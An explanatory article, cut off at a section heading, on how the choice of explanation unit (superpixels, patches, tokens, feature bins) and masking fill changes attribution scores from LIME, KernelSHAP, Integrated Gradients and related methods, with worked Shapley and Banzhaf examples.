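# Superpixels and Tokens as Units of Explanation: How Input Granularity Changes Image and Text Attributions

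## What is a unit of explanation, and why does one have to be chosen?

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. They take one input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and score each part by how much it contributed to the output. The scores are usually shown as a heat map, with strong colour over the parts that mattered and pale colour over the rest. An engineer can use the map to check whether a classifier recognised a cow from the animal itself or from the grass behind it, or which words led it to label a review "negative". Before computing the scores, someone has to decide what counts as a part, and neither photographs nor sentences have an obvious division into parts.

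A photograph of a husky in the snow, 224 pixels wide and 224 high, has 50,176 pixels, and each could have a score. A seven-by-seven grid would divide it into 49 squares. Cutting along the visible edges might give thirty irregular regions, such as an ear, a stretch of snow, and the dark fur round one eye. The question "How much did the ear contribute?" has a direct answer only with the irregular regions, because the ear is one of them. On the grid, the ear may share a square with the background, and at the pixel level it has several hundred separate scores, with no rule for combining them.

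In text, too, the choice of unit determines which parts receive scores. Dividing "The plot was unbelievable, but the acting saved it" into words gives "unbelievable" one score. A language model's tokenizer might split that word into pieces such as "un", "believ" and "able", and few readers would know how to interpret a separate score for "able". Dividing the sentence at the comma gives two scores, neither of which is for "unbelievable" alone.

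A unit of explanation is a part of the input that receives a single score, and granularity is how finely the units divide the input. The literature often takes both as given. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define an attribution as a list of numbers, one per input feature, that distributes credit for a prediction. They organise the methods around five choices: how to represent an absent feature, what to compare the input with, which path to follow between the two, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity to pass back through the network. How to divide the input into features is not one of the five. This omission matters little for a table of patient records, whose columns already have names, but someone has to decide what the features of a photograph are.

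### Hiding a unit

Many attribution methods, usually called perturbation methods, hide some units, run the model again and record how the output changes. The choice of unit matters most for these methods because they hide or keep each unit as a whole. A mask is a list of zeros and ones that marks which units to hide (0) and which to keep (1). With three units, the mask 1, 1, 0 hides only the last. A baseline is whatever replaces a hidden unit.

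Text needs no baseline value, because a word can simply be deleted. Most image models need a value at every pixel, so the masked parts must be filled with something: black, an average colour, or a patch that an inpainting program generates from the surroundings. Vision transformers are an exception because they can leave the masked parts out altogether, as *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) points out. Sokol and Flach (2020) give an example of how much depends on the filling in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*. A classifier gave their photograph of a husky an 83% probability of being an "Eskimo dog". They then covered every segment but one. The probability fell only to 77% when they painted each covered segment in its own average colour, but to 9% when they used black. The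 average colours had preserved enough of the edges for the model to recognise the dog, so those segments were not fully hidden.

Perturbation methods cannot easily use the smallest available unit and leave readers to group the results. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so hiding one of them rarely changes the model's output. The number of possible masks also doubles with every unit added. Ten words allow 1,024 masks, 49 squares allow about 560 trillion, and 50,176 pixels allow a number with some 15,000 digits. The query budget, meaning the number of masked inputs on which the model may run for one explanation, is typically a few hundred or a few thousand. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, add that masking pixels independently can act like an adversarial attack, in which a slight change to the input swings the model's confidence. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016),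 in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argue that nobody can be expected to follow an explanation that involves hundreds or thousands of features.

### Drawing the units

For images, a common unit is the superpixel, a connected group of pixels with similar colour and position. Two common segmentation algorithms both treat a pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position.

SLIC first spreads a chosen number of centres over the image. It assigns every pixel to the nearest centre, measuring distance in both colour and position, then moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats these two steps until the centres settle. The user sets roughly how many segments to make and the "compactness", which is the weight of position against colour. High compactness gives nearly square segments, while low compactness lets them follow the edges in the image.

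Quickshift, which LIME uses by default according to *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), has no preset number of segments. It estimates how crowded the five-dimensional space is around each pixel and links the pixel to its nearest neighbour in a more crowded spot. It then cuts every link longer than a set limit, and the clusters of pixels that remain linked are the superpixels. Their number depends on the settings and the picture.

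A patch is cruder than a superpixel because it is a square block on a fixed grid, drawn without regard to the image's content. Patches matter because of the vision transformer, a type of network that first cuts the image into patches and turns each into a list of numbers. These patches are part of the model, unlike superpixels, which are made only for the explanation. At the common size of 16 by 16 pixels, the husky photograph becomes 196 patches.

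Language models also have a fixed unit, the token, which a subword tokenizer draws from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of pieces. Byte-pair encoding, a widely used scheme, builds this vocabulary starting from single characters or bytes. It repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large body of text into a new piece, until the vocabulary is full. Frequent words become single tokens. A rare word splits into pieces that may or may not match its prefix, stem and ending, because the merges depend on frequency, not grammar. The same word can be one token for one model and three for another.

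### From masks to scores

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, shows most clearly where the unit enters an explanation method. For an image, it works as follows.

1. Divide the image into M superpixels.
2. Draw random masks of length M. Ribeiro and colleagues first pick at random how many units to keep, then which ones; other versions toss a coin for each unit.
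3. Build the masked image for each mask, run the model on it and note the probability of the class in question.
4. Give each masked image a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original, so that lightly masked images count for more.
5. Fit a surrogate, a simple model that predicts the noted probabilities from the masks alone. It is normally linear: g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M, where zᵢ is 1 if unit i is visible and 0 if not. The fit minimises the weighted sum of squared errors.

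The coefficient φᵢ is the score of unit i, an estimate of how much the output changes when that unit is visible. To keep the result readable, Ribeiro and colleagues let only K units have nonzero coefficients, with K set to ten for their photographs. One explanation of Google's Inception network took about ten minutes. The surrogate's input is M zeros and ones, one for each superpixel, so it cannot distinguish between pixels within the same superpixel.

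The procedure for text is the same, with words in place of superpixels. In the original version, each unit is a vocabulary word rather than a position in the text, so masking "not" removes every occurrence of it at once.

KernelSHAP keeps nearly all of this and changes the weights in step 4. It comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who wanted the coefficients to equal Shapley values. The Shapley value is an idea from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players: add the players one at a time, note how much the payoff changes when player i joins, and average that change over all possible orders of joining. Here the players are the units and the payoff is the model's output. Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted linear fit recovers these values if a mask that keeps k of the M units has the weight

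(M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)],

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of M. With ten units, a mask that keeps one or hides one weighs 70 times as much as a mask that keeps five. For the fully hidden and the intact input the formula gives infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at those two points. LIME's weights, by contrast, favour only the neighbourhood of the intact input. In practice KernelSHAP also works from a sample of masks, so its coefficients approximate the Shapley values.

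The same units can receive different scores from the same model outputs if the attribution method weights those outputs differently. Suppose, as an invented example, that a sentiment model puts the probability of "positive" at 0.5 for an empty text, 0.9 for "good", 0.4 for "not" and 0.1 for "not good". Adding "good" raises the output by 0.4 if the text is empty and lowers it by 0.3 if "not" is already there. The Shapley value of "good" is the average of these two changes, +0.05. For "not" the changes are −0.1 and −0.8, which average −0.45. The two scores sum to −0.40, exactly the difference between the outputs for the empty and full texts. A LIME-style linear model can be fitted to the same four outputs, with weight 1 for the full text, 0.5 for each single word and 0.25 for the empty text. It scores "not" at −0.57 and "good" at −0.07, so the score for "good" changes sign, and it predicts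 0.18 for the full text instead of 0.1. The methods disagree because the two words interact, meaning that together they have an effect that separate scores cannot fully represent when added up. A test of how changing the unit affects the scores therefore has to keep the weighting fixed.

Gradient methods need no masks. They compute how sensitive the output is to each number in the model's input. Integrated Gradients, a standard example, averages the gradient of the output along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one, then multiplies each number's average gradient by its change from the baseline. For an image, this gives a score for every colour value of every pixel. For a text, the method scores each number in a token's embedding, the list of often several hundred numbers that represents the token, and these scores are then combined into one per token. Scores for larger units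 are also computed afterwards. Blücher and colleagues, for example, get superpixel scores from such a method by averaging the pixel scores inside each superpixel. The choice of superpixels therefore affects only how the scores are grouped, whereas in LIME it changes the inputs on which the model runs. Even so, choosing an average or a sum can change how the regions rank.

### What the model reads, what the method hides and what the reader sees

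An explanation can involve up to three kinds of unit, and papers do not always specify which one they are discussing. The model takes pixels, patches or tokens as input, and its architecture fixes these. The user selects the units that the perturbation method hides. The display shows scores over areas or words that may match neither the model's input units nor the hidden ones.

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, hides one unit and displays another. The classifiers in their experiments read pixels. The method draws random masks on a coarse grid, seven by seven in the original implementation, enlarges them with soft edges and shifts them by random amounts. A pixel's score is the model's average output over the masks, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each. The map looks very fine-grained because it has a value for every pixel, but adjacent pixels are almost always hidden or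 visible together, so their scores can hardly differ. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, applied the soft masks to LIME, KernelSHAP and other methods, which shows that one can choose the displayed unit separately from the hidden one.

A text model may read subword tokens, while the explanation is computed by hiding whole words and displayed by colouring them. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, note that scores may belong to words, sub-words or characters, and that coloured words are the most common display. In their study, fifty crowdworkers saw sentences with randomly assigned scores and gave 7,500 ratings of how important one word had been to the model. The length of the word shifted the ratings, even though the colour showed the importance directly. A longer word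 makes a larger patch of colour, and the effect disappeared when bar charts replaced the colouring.

Sokol and Flach call the layer between the model's data and the reader an interpretable representation. It translates the raw input into concepts that people can understand, which for images and text means a list of units, each present or absent. They write that the representation "defines the question that the explanation answers". The definition appears in both the 2020 paper and the journal version, *Interpretable representations in explainable AI* (Sokol and Flach, 2024). The representation includes masking as well as segmentation, because a zero in the list has no meaning until someone specifies what a missing segment looks like.

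If two people explain the same output, one with 49 squares and the other with 30 superpixels, their scores can differ without either having made a mistake. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about LIME in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, saying that a new segmentation changes the explanation problem itself. But a representation can also be wrong for its purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The evidence is a tint over the whole picture, which no list of present and absent superpixels can express. A representation can also fail to answer its intended question when units marked "absent" are not absent to the model, as with the husky at 77%.

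### Checking the scores

Faithfulness is the degree to which scores reflect what the model's output depends on. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) stresses that the concept has no agreed definition. Under the most widely used definition, removing an important feature should lower the model's performance.

Petsiuk and colleagues turned this into two tests. The deletion test removes pixels in order from highest to lowest score and plots the probability of the predicted class. A steep fall, and so a small area under the curve, suggests a good explanation. The insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order. For this test, a large area is better.

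Both tests depend heavily on the baseline. Blücher and colleagues ran them under 40 combinations of baseline, number of superpixels and model. Removing the most influential parts first gave 17 different rankings of the same attribution methods, and removing the least influential first gave 23. They proposed the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), which is the area under the curve when the least influential pixels are removed first minus the area when the most influential are removed first. An explanation no better than chance scores about zero. Using SRG reduced the number of rankings to seven. This seems to be only a partial fix, because *Back to the Baseline* (2025) computed SRG for twelve attribution methods with ten baselines and found that the ranking still changed with the baseline. It attributes the different result to the earlier tests having left out baselines that remove a great deal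 of information.

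## What does regrouping the input do to the scores?

Given a score for every pixel, one can score the dog's ear by adding up the scores of its pixels, or by treating the ear as a single unit that is hidden or kept whole and computing all the scores again. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, call the sum "post-grouped Shapley" and the recomputed score "groupShapley". The two scores often differ, by an amount that depends on how the model combines the units.

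### Merging two units

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "bicycle" if the front wheel (a), the rear wheel (b) and the frame (c) are all visible, and 0 otherwise. The parts can appear in six orders. The output changes from 0 to 1 when the last part appears, and each part comes last in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

Merging the wheels into one unit leaves only two orders, wheels first or frame first, so the wheels and the frame each score 1/2. As separate units, the wheels had a combined score of 2/3. The frame's score has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, although neither the frame nor the classifier has changed. Shapley values must still add up to the whole change in output, so the other units gain whatever a merged unit loses.

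The Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups, gives each wheel its own score while respecting the grouping. *New results on egalitarian values for games with a priori unions* (2024) describes its two steps as a game among the groups followed by a game within each group. In the bicycle example, the wheels receive 1/2 as a group and split it into 1/4 each, while the frame keeps 1/2. Averaging over only the orders in which the members of a group arrive consecutively gives the same scores. Those orders are abc, bac, cab and cba, and the frame comes last in two of them and each wheel in one.

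The Owen scores within a group always add up to the Shapley value of the merged group, as He, Shan and Zhou (2025) note in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*. The drawback is that the frame now scores twice as much as a wheel, even though the classifier treats all three parts identically. SHAP's software applies the same scheme to nested groups of pixels or tokens.

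### The general rule

To see when merging changes the scores, it helps to write the model's output as a sum of interaction terms. Let v(S) be the output when only the units in S are visible, minus the output when everything is hidden. A single unit's term is its own v. For a larger set T, the term is whatever the smaller sets inside T leave unexplained:

d(T) = v(T) − Σ d(R), summed over every non-empty R strictly inside T.

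Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends. For the earlier phrase "not good", the term for "good" is +0.4, the term for "not" is −0.1, and the term for the pair is −0.7. These must add up to −0.4, the change in output from 0.5 for the empty text to 0.1 for the full phrase. In the bicycle example, the term for the full set {a, b, c} is 1 and every other term is zero.

The Shapley value splits each term equally among the units in it:

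φᵢ = Σ d(T) / |T|, summed over every T that contains unit i.

For "good" this gives 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05, the same value as averaging over orders. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) places this equal split in a larger family of rules that all distribute the full total but may divide each term unequally. An equal split depends on what counts as a unit, so merging units can change the scores.

After merging, the Shapley value splits each term equally among the groups that the term touches. Suppose a term involves t units spread over m groups, and group G holds q of them. If the units have separate scores, those in G together receive a share of q/t. If the groups are the units, G receives 1/m. Adding up the differences gives the general rule:

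(score of merged G) − (sum of its members' scores) = Σ d(T) · (1/m − q/t), summed over every T that touches G.

The difference is 1 − 1 = 0 for a term with one unit or a pair inside G, and 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 for a pair with one unit in G and one elsewhere. Main effects and pairwise interactions therefore never cause a discrepancy, however strong they are.

An interaction contributes to the gap only if it involves three or more units, divided unevenly among the groups that contain them. If G holds two of three interacting units and another group holds the third, G's share falls from 2/3 to 1/2, as it did for the wheels. The shares don't change if all three units are in one group or if each is in a different group. With four units, a two-and-two split also changes nothing, but a three-and-one split reduces the share of the group with three from 3/4 to 1/2.

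Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) derive the same cancellation in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* for scores that divide up a model's predictive performance instead of a single output. They suggest using the gap to measure higher-order interactions between groups. A large gap shows that such interactions exist, but a gap of zero does not rule them out, because an interaction that is split evenly adds nothing to the gap and terms with opposite signs can cancel.

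### When the gap is likely to be large

Few models require every part of an object, as the bicycle classifier does, but redundancy between parts has the same effect. If any one of the three parts is enough for an output of 1, each part has a term of +1, each pair has −1 to correct for double counting, and the triple has +1 because the pair terms subtract too much when all three parts are present. The separate Shapley values are still 1/3 each, and merging the wheels still gives 1/2 and 1/2. Neighbouring pixels are often redundant in this way, so higher-order terms should be common in images.

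When pixels are scored individually, the number of pixels in a region can act as a weight. If a model needs all 1,000 pixels in two regions, one of 800 pixels and one of 200, the pixel scores add up to 0.8 and 0.2, but the regions score 0.5 each when treated as single units. If the regions had 999 pixels and 1 pixel, the pixel scores would add up to 0.999 and 0.001, and the regions would still score 0.5 each.

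The scale of the output matters too. Suppose a text classifier starts at log-odds of −3 and each of three words adds 2. There are no interactions on the log-odds scale, so two merged words score 4, the sum of their separate scores. Converting log-odds to probability is nonlinear and creates interactions of every order. The probabilities with zero, one, two and three words visible are about 0.05, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.95. Because of this conversion alone, two of the words have Shapley values that sum to 0.60 but score 0.68 as a merged unit.

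Jullum and colleagues prove that the sum and the recomputed score agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and features in different groups are statistically independent. These conditions are stricter than necessary, because pairwise interactions between groups do not break the agreement. Independence matters because their method predicts hidden features from visible ones. If two features are correlated, the visible one carries information about the hidden one, so v can contain interactions even when the model has none. Inpainting a hidden image region from its surroundings could have a similar effect.

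Jullum and colleagues simulated ten features in either three or five groups. For linear models, the gap grew with the correlation between features. Adding products of two features from different groups did not visibly change the gap, as the rule predicts. However, a model with more complicated pairwise terms across groups showed a large gap even when the features were independent and the exact gap should have been zero. Sampling error may be partly responsible, because they estimated v from 1,000 random samples. But the same kind of term within groups produced no such gap, and the explanation remains unclear.

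### Choosing between the sum and the merged score

Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sum. The merged scores are proper Shapley values for the groups, and they take much less computation. Putting 50 features into five groups cuts the number of terms in the Shapley formula by a factor of more than ten trillion. The sum does have one advantage for comparing segmentations. It never changes the underlying scores, so redrawing one region doesn't affect the score of any other. The merged score suits someone who wants to treat the region as a single unit that is either present or absent.

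Even when adding the members' scores and merging the members into one player give the same result, that result may not show how important the group is. In *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, Kępczyński and Skibski (2025) describe four players: A and B together produce one unit of a good, and C and D together produce another. The pair A and B scores 1 by either method, and so does the pair A and C. Yet removing A and B eliminates one unit of output, while removing A and C eliminates both.

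They propose the Union Shapley value, which counts each interaction term once for a group, however many of the group's members the term includes. It gives the group of A and B a score of 1/2, and the group of A and C a score of 1. For the two bicycle wheels it gives 1/3, while their individual scores sum to 2/3 and their merged score is 1/2, because each method measures something different about the same classifier.

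### Linear surrogates

LIME weights its masks differently from KernelSHAP, so merging has a different effect on its scores. In the simplest case, every possible mask has equal weight. Each unit is then visible in half the masks, independently of the others, so its least-squares coefficient is the average output with the unit visible minus the average output with it hidden. This difference is the Banzhaf value from game theory.

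A unit in an interaction of t units receives d(T)/2^(t−1), because the other t − 1 units are all visible in 1/2^(t−1) of the masks. For the bicycle, each wheel and the frame score 1/4. Merging the wheels into one unit doubles the frame's score to 1/2 but leaves the wheels' combined score at 1/2.

When two units merge, the Banzhaf value of the merged unit equals the sum of their separate values, as it does for the wheels, whatever the model. This doesn't always hold for larger groups. Merging all three parts gives a score of 1, although their separate scores add up to 3/4. Unlike Shapley values, the surrogate's coefficients need not add up to the change in the model's output, because the surrogate fits the outputs only approximately. The model's output for the intact bicycle is 1, but the surrogate predicts 1/2 with three units and 3/4 with two.

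This makes fine units a poor choice for a model that relies on long combinations. When ten words interact, each word receives only 1/512 of the interaction's size, and all ten together receive about 2%. If the same ten words form two groups of five, each group receives half.

LIME's locality weights change these figures by giving more weight to masks that hide fewer units. If the weight halves with each hidden unit, each part of the bicycle scores 4/9. Once the two wheels are merged into one unit, that unit and the frame score 2/3 each, so the wheels' score no longer matches their earlier total of 8/9. Merging also changes the weights, because hiding both wheels now counts as hiding one unit rather than two. As the weights concentrate on masks that hide at most one unit, every score approaches 1, which is the fall in output when that unit alone is hidden. LIME's usual weighting function has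 a different shape and would give different scores, but they would also depend on the number of units.

### Adding up gradients

Integrated Gradients does not have this problem, because it scores every input number along the same straight line from the baseline to the real input. A group's score is the change in output that comes from its numbers as they move along that line, which by the chain rule equals the sum of the members' scores. In the bicycle example, suppose each part's visibility goes from 0 to 1 and the output is a × b × c, where a and b are the wheels and c is the frame. When all three values equal α, the gradient for each part is α², which averages 1/3 between 0 and 1. If a single control g sets both wheels, the output becomes g² × c. The gradient for g is 2α², which averages 2/3, and the frame stays at 1/3.

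| Method | Two wheels, scored separately and added | Two wheels as one unit | Frame before merging | Frame after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Linear surrogate, equal weights | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Linear surrogate, weight halves per hidden unit | 8/9 | 2/3 | 4/9 | 2/3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The invariance holds only for a fixed baseline and a fixed path. If the path adds both wheels before the frame, the output stays at 0 until the frame appears, and the frame gets the whole score. A method that chooses its path based on the grouping would therefore lose the invariance.

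For text, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, compute sentence scores either "indirectly", by adding up token scores, or "directly", by dropping whole sentences. They justify the indirect method for both SHAP and Integrated Gradients on the grounds that token scores add up to the model's output, and by assuming that features are independent. For Integrated Gradients, the sum of a sentence's token scores is the sentence's score. For SHAP, a correct overall total does not guarantee the right split between sentences, just as 2/3 + 1/3 and 1/2 + 1/2 both equal 1 in the bicycle example.

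### Sum, mean or maximum

Anyone who starts from pixel scores also has to decide how to combine them, and the choice can change the ranking. For example, one region might have 900 pixels with an average score of 0.001, and another 100 pixels with an average of 0.004. The large region ranks first by sum, with 0.9 against 0.4, but the small region ranks first by mean.

The maximum depends on a single pixel in each region, and the sum and mean don't determine it. If the highest score is 0.002 in the large region and 0.05 in the small one, the small region ranks higher. A single pixel scoring 0.06 in the large region would reverse the ranking while hardly changing that region's mean.

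Of the three, only the sum preserves the total. If the pixel scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, so do the region sums, and each sum is the part of that change attributed to the region. But the ranking by sum depends on where the segmentation algorithm draws boundaries. Splitting the large region into three equal pieces with the same mean gives each piece a sum of 0.3, below the small region's 0.4, but leaves their means at 0.001. The mean measures score per pixel, which is useful for deciding which pixels to remove first when only a fixed number can be removed, but it can give a large region a low score even if the region contains a small, important detail. Positive and negative scores also cancel in both the sum and the mean, so a region with strong evidence for and against a class can end up near zero.

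Text raises the same choice when a tokenizer splits a word into several pieces and each piece has its own score.

### The same problem in tables

Table columns come with names, but someone still decides how to encode their contents. Age can be a number or a range, and race can have four categories or two. Putting ages into ranges merges values within one unit, not several units, so the rule above does not apply directly. But it raises a similar question of whether a routine choice of representation can change the explanation of an unchanged model.

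Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) show in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that regrouping a feature's values can change its importance ranking. They used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature according to SHAP. When they divided age into twelve equal ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range, without changing the classifier, age fell to fifth place.

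They then searched for range boundaries that would make age look as unimportant as possible. They also checked how often the scores still added up to the class the model had originally predicted. On the income data, this held for 88.6% of people when age was split into two ranges and about 95% when it was split into seven. In a second task, predicting public health insurance, combining White and Black people into one category brought the apparent importance of race close to zero. When describing the experiments, they say the classifier stayed fixed during these searches, but they formally define the attack with a classifier trained on the re-encoded data. The largest shift they report, in which age moved by as many as 20 places, comes from separate experiments in which they did retrain the classifier, so it reflects changes to both the model and the representation.

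*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) compares SHAP and LIME in a more controlled way. Patel trained a random forest on an older census dataset and froze it, then grouped ages into three, five or ten bins and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of their bin. The bins had either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people, which made six conditions. Patel used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain the same 120 predictions in each condition.

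Both methods use random samples, so their scores vary from run to run. Patel measured this noise by repeating each explanation on unchanged data. Binning moved KernelSHAP's score for age by more than its noise in all six conditions, with a median change of 2.4 to 59 times the noise level. LIME's score moved by more than its noise in only two conditions, both with three bins. But LIME's noise was about five times as large as KernelSHAP's after Patel put the scores on a common scale, so this result does not make LIME the more reliable method.

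Binning barely changed the feature rankings. The median rank correlation between the original and binned explanations was at least 0.979 in every condition, where 1 means an identical order, and the top three features typically stayed the same. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. Yet 45% to 94% of people, depending on the condition, had a large change in KernelSHAP's score for age with no change in predicted class.

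The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Hwang and colleagues track the rank of one feature, partly using bin boundaries chosen to lower it, while Patel compares the order of all twelve features using ordinary bins. The rank correlation across all twelve can stay high even when one feature moves several places. If the first feature drops to fifth and the next four each move up one place, the correlation is still 0.93. With three equal-width bins, the rank of age itself changed by at least one place for 80% of people under KernelSHAP.

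Neither study isolates the effect of regrouping on the explanation alone. Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, binning age in front of a frozen model is exactly equivalent to explaining the original model for a person with a slightly different age, against reference data with altered ages. Some of the change in score therefore comes from a change in the model's input. The evidence also covers only one dataset, one feature and one type of model. But the noise measurement applies directly to images and text, where two LIME explanations with different superpixels may differ no more than two runs with the same superpixels.

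## What goes wrong when the units are too small or too large?

Merging units can change their scores even if hiding a unit removes all its information and the model can run on every possible mask. In practice neither condition holds. Hiding a small unit often removes little of its information, and as units get smaller, there are soon too many scores to estimate within the query budget. Large units mostly avoid these two problems, but a single score for a large area can obscure how its parts contribute.

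### Small segments and average colours

By default, LIME hides a superpixel by filling it with its own average colour. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so the smaller the superpixel, the less this changes it. A segment containing a whole husky becomes a grey blob, but one containing only a bit of grey fur becomes slightly smoother grey fur. Filling every segment of a fine division this way gives a mosaic in which the dog may still be recognisable.

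Sokol and Flach measured how much this matters using square photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They used SLIC to cut each photograph into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 segments. They then covered between none and all of the segments, with 100 random selections at each step, and recorded how much the probability of the originally predicted class changed. They repeated this with eleven fills: six fixed colours, four random colour schemes and the segment's average colour.

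Ten of the eleven fills behaved almost identically, whatever the number of segments. The exception, the average colour, moved the probability less, and the difference grew as the number of segments rose from 5 to 40. Small segments can therefore be hidden with other fills, but the average colour hides them poorly. Sokol and Flach advise against using it at all. They also expect it to fail on larger segments with little variation, such as a blurred background in a portrait.

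In the husky photograph, average colours hid far less than black did. The 2024 version of the test adds a third fill, which gives each covered segment its own random colour. This lowered the probability of "Eskimo dog" from 84% to only 56%, apparently because the colour changes between neighbouring segments preserved their outlines. Using one colour throughout removes the outlines between hidden segments, but the edge between hidden and visible areas remains. No colour is sure to be neutral either, since a blue fill might suggest sky or water.

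The fill can also change the ranking of the segments. In Sokol and Flach's *LIMEtree* (2020), the two highest-scoring segments of a husky photograph had LIME scores of 0.41 and 0.33 when masked segments were filled with average colours. With the same masks but a black fill, their scores were 0.30 and 0.33, so they swapped places.

### Outlines and leftover pixels

Changing the fill does not always solve the problem. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight simple fills on a photograph of a band-aid: black, the average colour of the segment, of its neighbours and of the whole image, and four kinds of median colour. None of the eight LIME explanations ranked the segment with the band-aid first.

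They give two reasons for such failures. The fill may be too close to the original colour, as with the husky's fur, or the shape of the superpixel may reveal what was in it. A segment that follows the edges of a band-aid still has the shape of a band-aid after someone paints it grey. Square patches and larger segments that include some of the surroundings don't trace the object this way. The band-aid photograph shows that all eight fills can miss an object. But it is only one image, and default LIME was already known to fail on it, so it can't show how often this happens.

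Lindl and colleagues' own method, LILI, fills the hidden segments with LaMa, a network that generates plausible content from the rest of the image. LILI did rank the band-aid first. But LaMa can paint an object back in if any trace of it is left. Quickshift tends to leave thin strips of an object just outside the segment's border, and in a photograph of rose hips these strips were enough for LaMa to restore the rose hips. LILI can therefore also hide a margin around each segment, which made the rose hips disappear. In other examples, the classifier's confidence fell sharply with a margin of 8 pixels, while without one the object remained visible and the confidence stayed high.

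A fixed margin distorts small units more than large ones. An 8-pixel margin on every side expands a 20-by-20-pixel segment to 36 by 36, more than tripling its area, but increases the area of a 60-by-60 segment by only 60%. The hidden area then no longer matches the area that receives the score, and the hidden areas of neighbouring segments overlap.

Lindl and colleagues tested several margins on 100 ImageNet images. They cropped each image to the smallest rectangle that contained its high-scoring segments and ran the classifier on the crop. The crop's own score is lower, which is better, when the crop is small and the classifier gives it a high probability. LIME averaged −1.63, LILI without a margin −1.77 and LILI with a 3-pixel margin −1.82. With an 8-pixel margin, LILI averaged −1.69, worse than with no margin. These differences are modest compared with the variation between images, since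 the middle half of the crop scores spanned more than one point under every method.

### When neighbours can replace each other

Even with a perfect fill, hiding one unit at a time can miss parts of the image that the model uses. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "dog" if at least one half of the dog's face is visible, and 0 otherwise. Hiding either half alone changes nothing, so both halves get a score of zero, although hiding them together would change the output from 1 to 0.

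This kind of method, called occlusion, measures what a patch adds to the otherwise complete input and ignores every other combination of patches, as Sarpong and Commey explain. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) similarly criticizes hiding single elements and notes that occluding patches gives better results than occluding single pixels.

Methods that hide several units at once give redundant parts some credit. The Shapley value of each half is 1/2, because whichever half is added first raises the output to 1. A linear surrogate fitted with equal weight on every mask also gives 1/2 each. If a mask's weight halves with every hidden unit, the surrogate's scores fall to 1/3 each, and they approach zero as the weights concentrate on lightly masked inputs. LIME gives more weight to images close to the original, so it behaves more like occlusion.

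Finer units make this worse. If the face consists of ten segments and any one of them is enough, each has a Shapley value of 1/10, but the equal-weight surrogate gives each only 1/512. It gives the same weight when all ten are needed, so that weight doesn't show whether a segment is indispensable or easily replaced.

In practice the surrogate may not capture even that much. Only one of the 1,024 possible masks over these ten segments hides the whole face. If each segment has a 50% chance of being hidden, a sample of 300 masks has about a 75% chance of missing that one. When it does, the output is 1 for every mask in the sample, and LIME gives every part of the dog a score of zero. KernelSHAP avoids this failure because its surrogate has to match the output for the fully hidden input.

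In an early example, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of different sizes in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. The resulting map focused on the main subject only when the squares were large. They attribute the effect of size to the nonlinearity of neural networks, which makes the result depend heavily on how many pixels are removed together. Redundancy and weak removal would both produce this pattern, and the two can't be told apart from the figure alone.

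Small units can receive nonzero scores even when their information is redundant. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes an experiment that removed one pixel at a time from a photograph of an elephant. The researchers expected no effect, but the prediction changed. They found it hard to interpret which pixels counted for the class and which against it, and recommended larger patches for that purpose. The adversarial effect that Petsiuk and colleagues warned about may explain the result, in which case a pixel's score would reveal little about the elephant.

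Enlarging the units helps only if the parts that can replace each other are in the same unit. Merging the two halves of the face gives a single unit with a score of 1. But if the photograph shows two dogs at opposite ends of a garden, no ordinary superpixel will contain both. Hiding either dog alone leaves the output at 1, however well the segments fit the dogs.

Inpainting can create redundancy that the classifier doesn't have. Lindl and colleagues point out that an object split between two superpixels may disappear only if both are hidden, since an inpainting network can rebuild one half from the other. They suggest that this dependence on neighbouring superpixels is one reason LILI's explanations are slightly less stable than LIME's. Over ten runs per image with the same segments, agreement between rankings was 0.85 for LILI and 0.89 for LIME, where 1 means identical rankings.

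### How many units can a query budget support?

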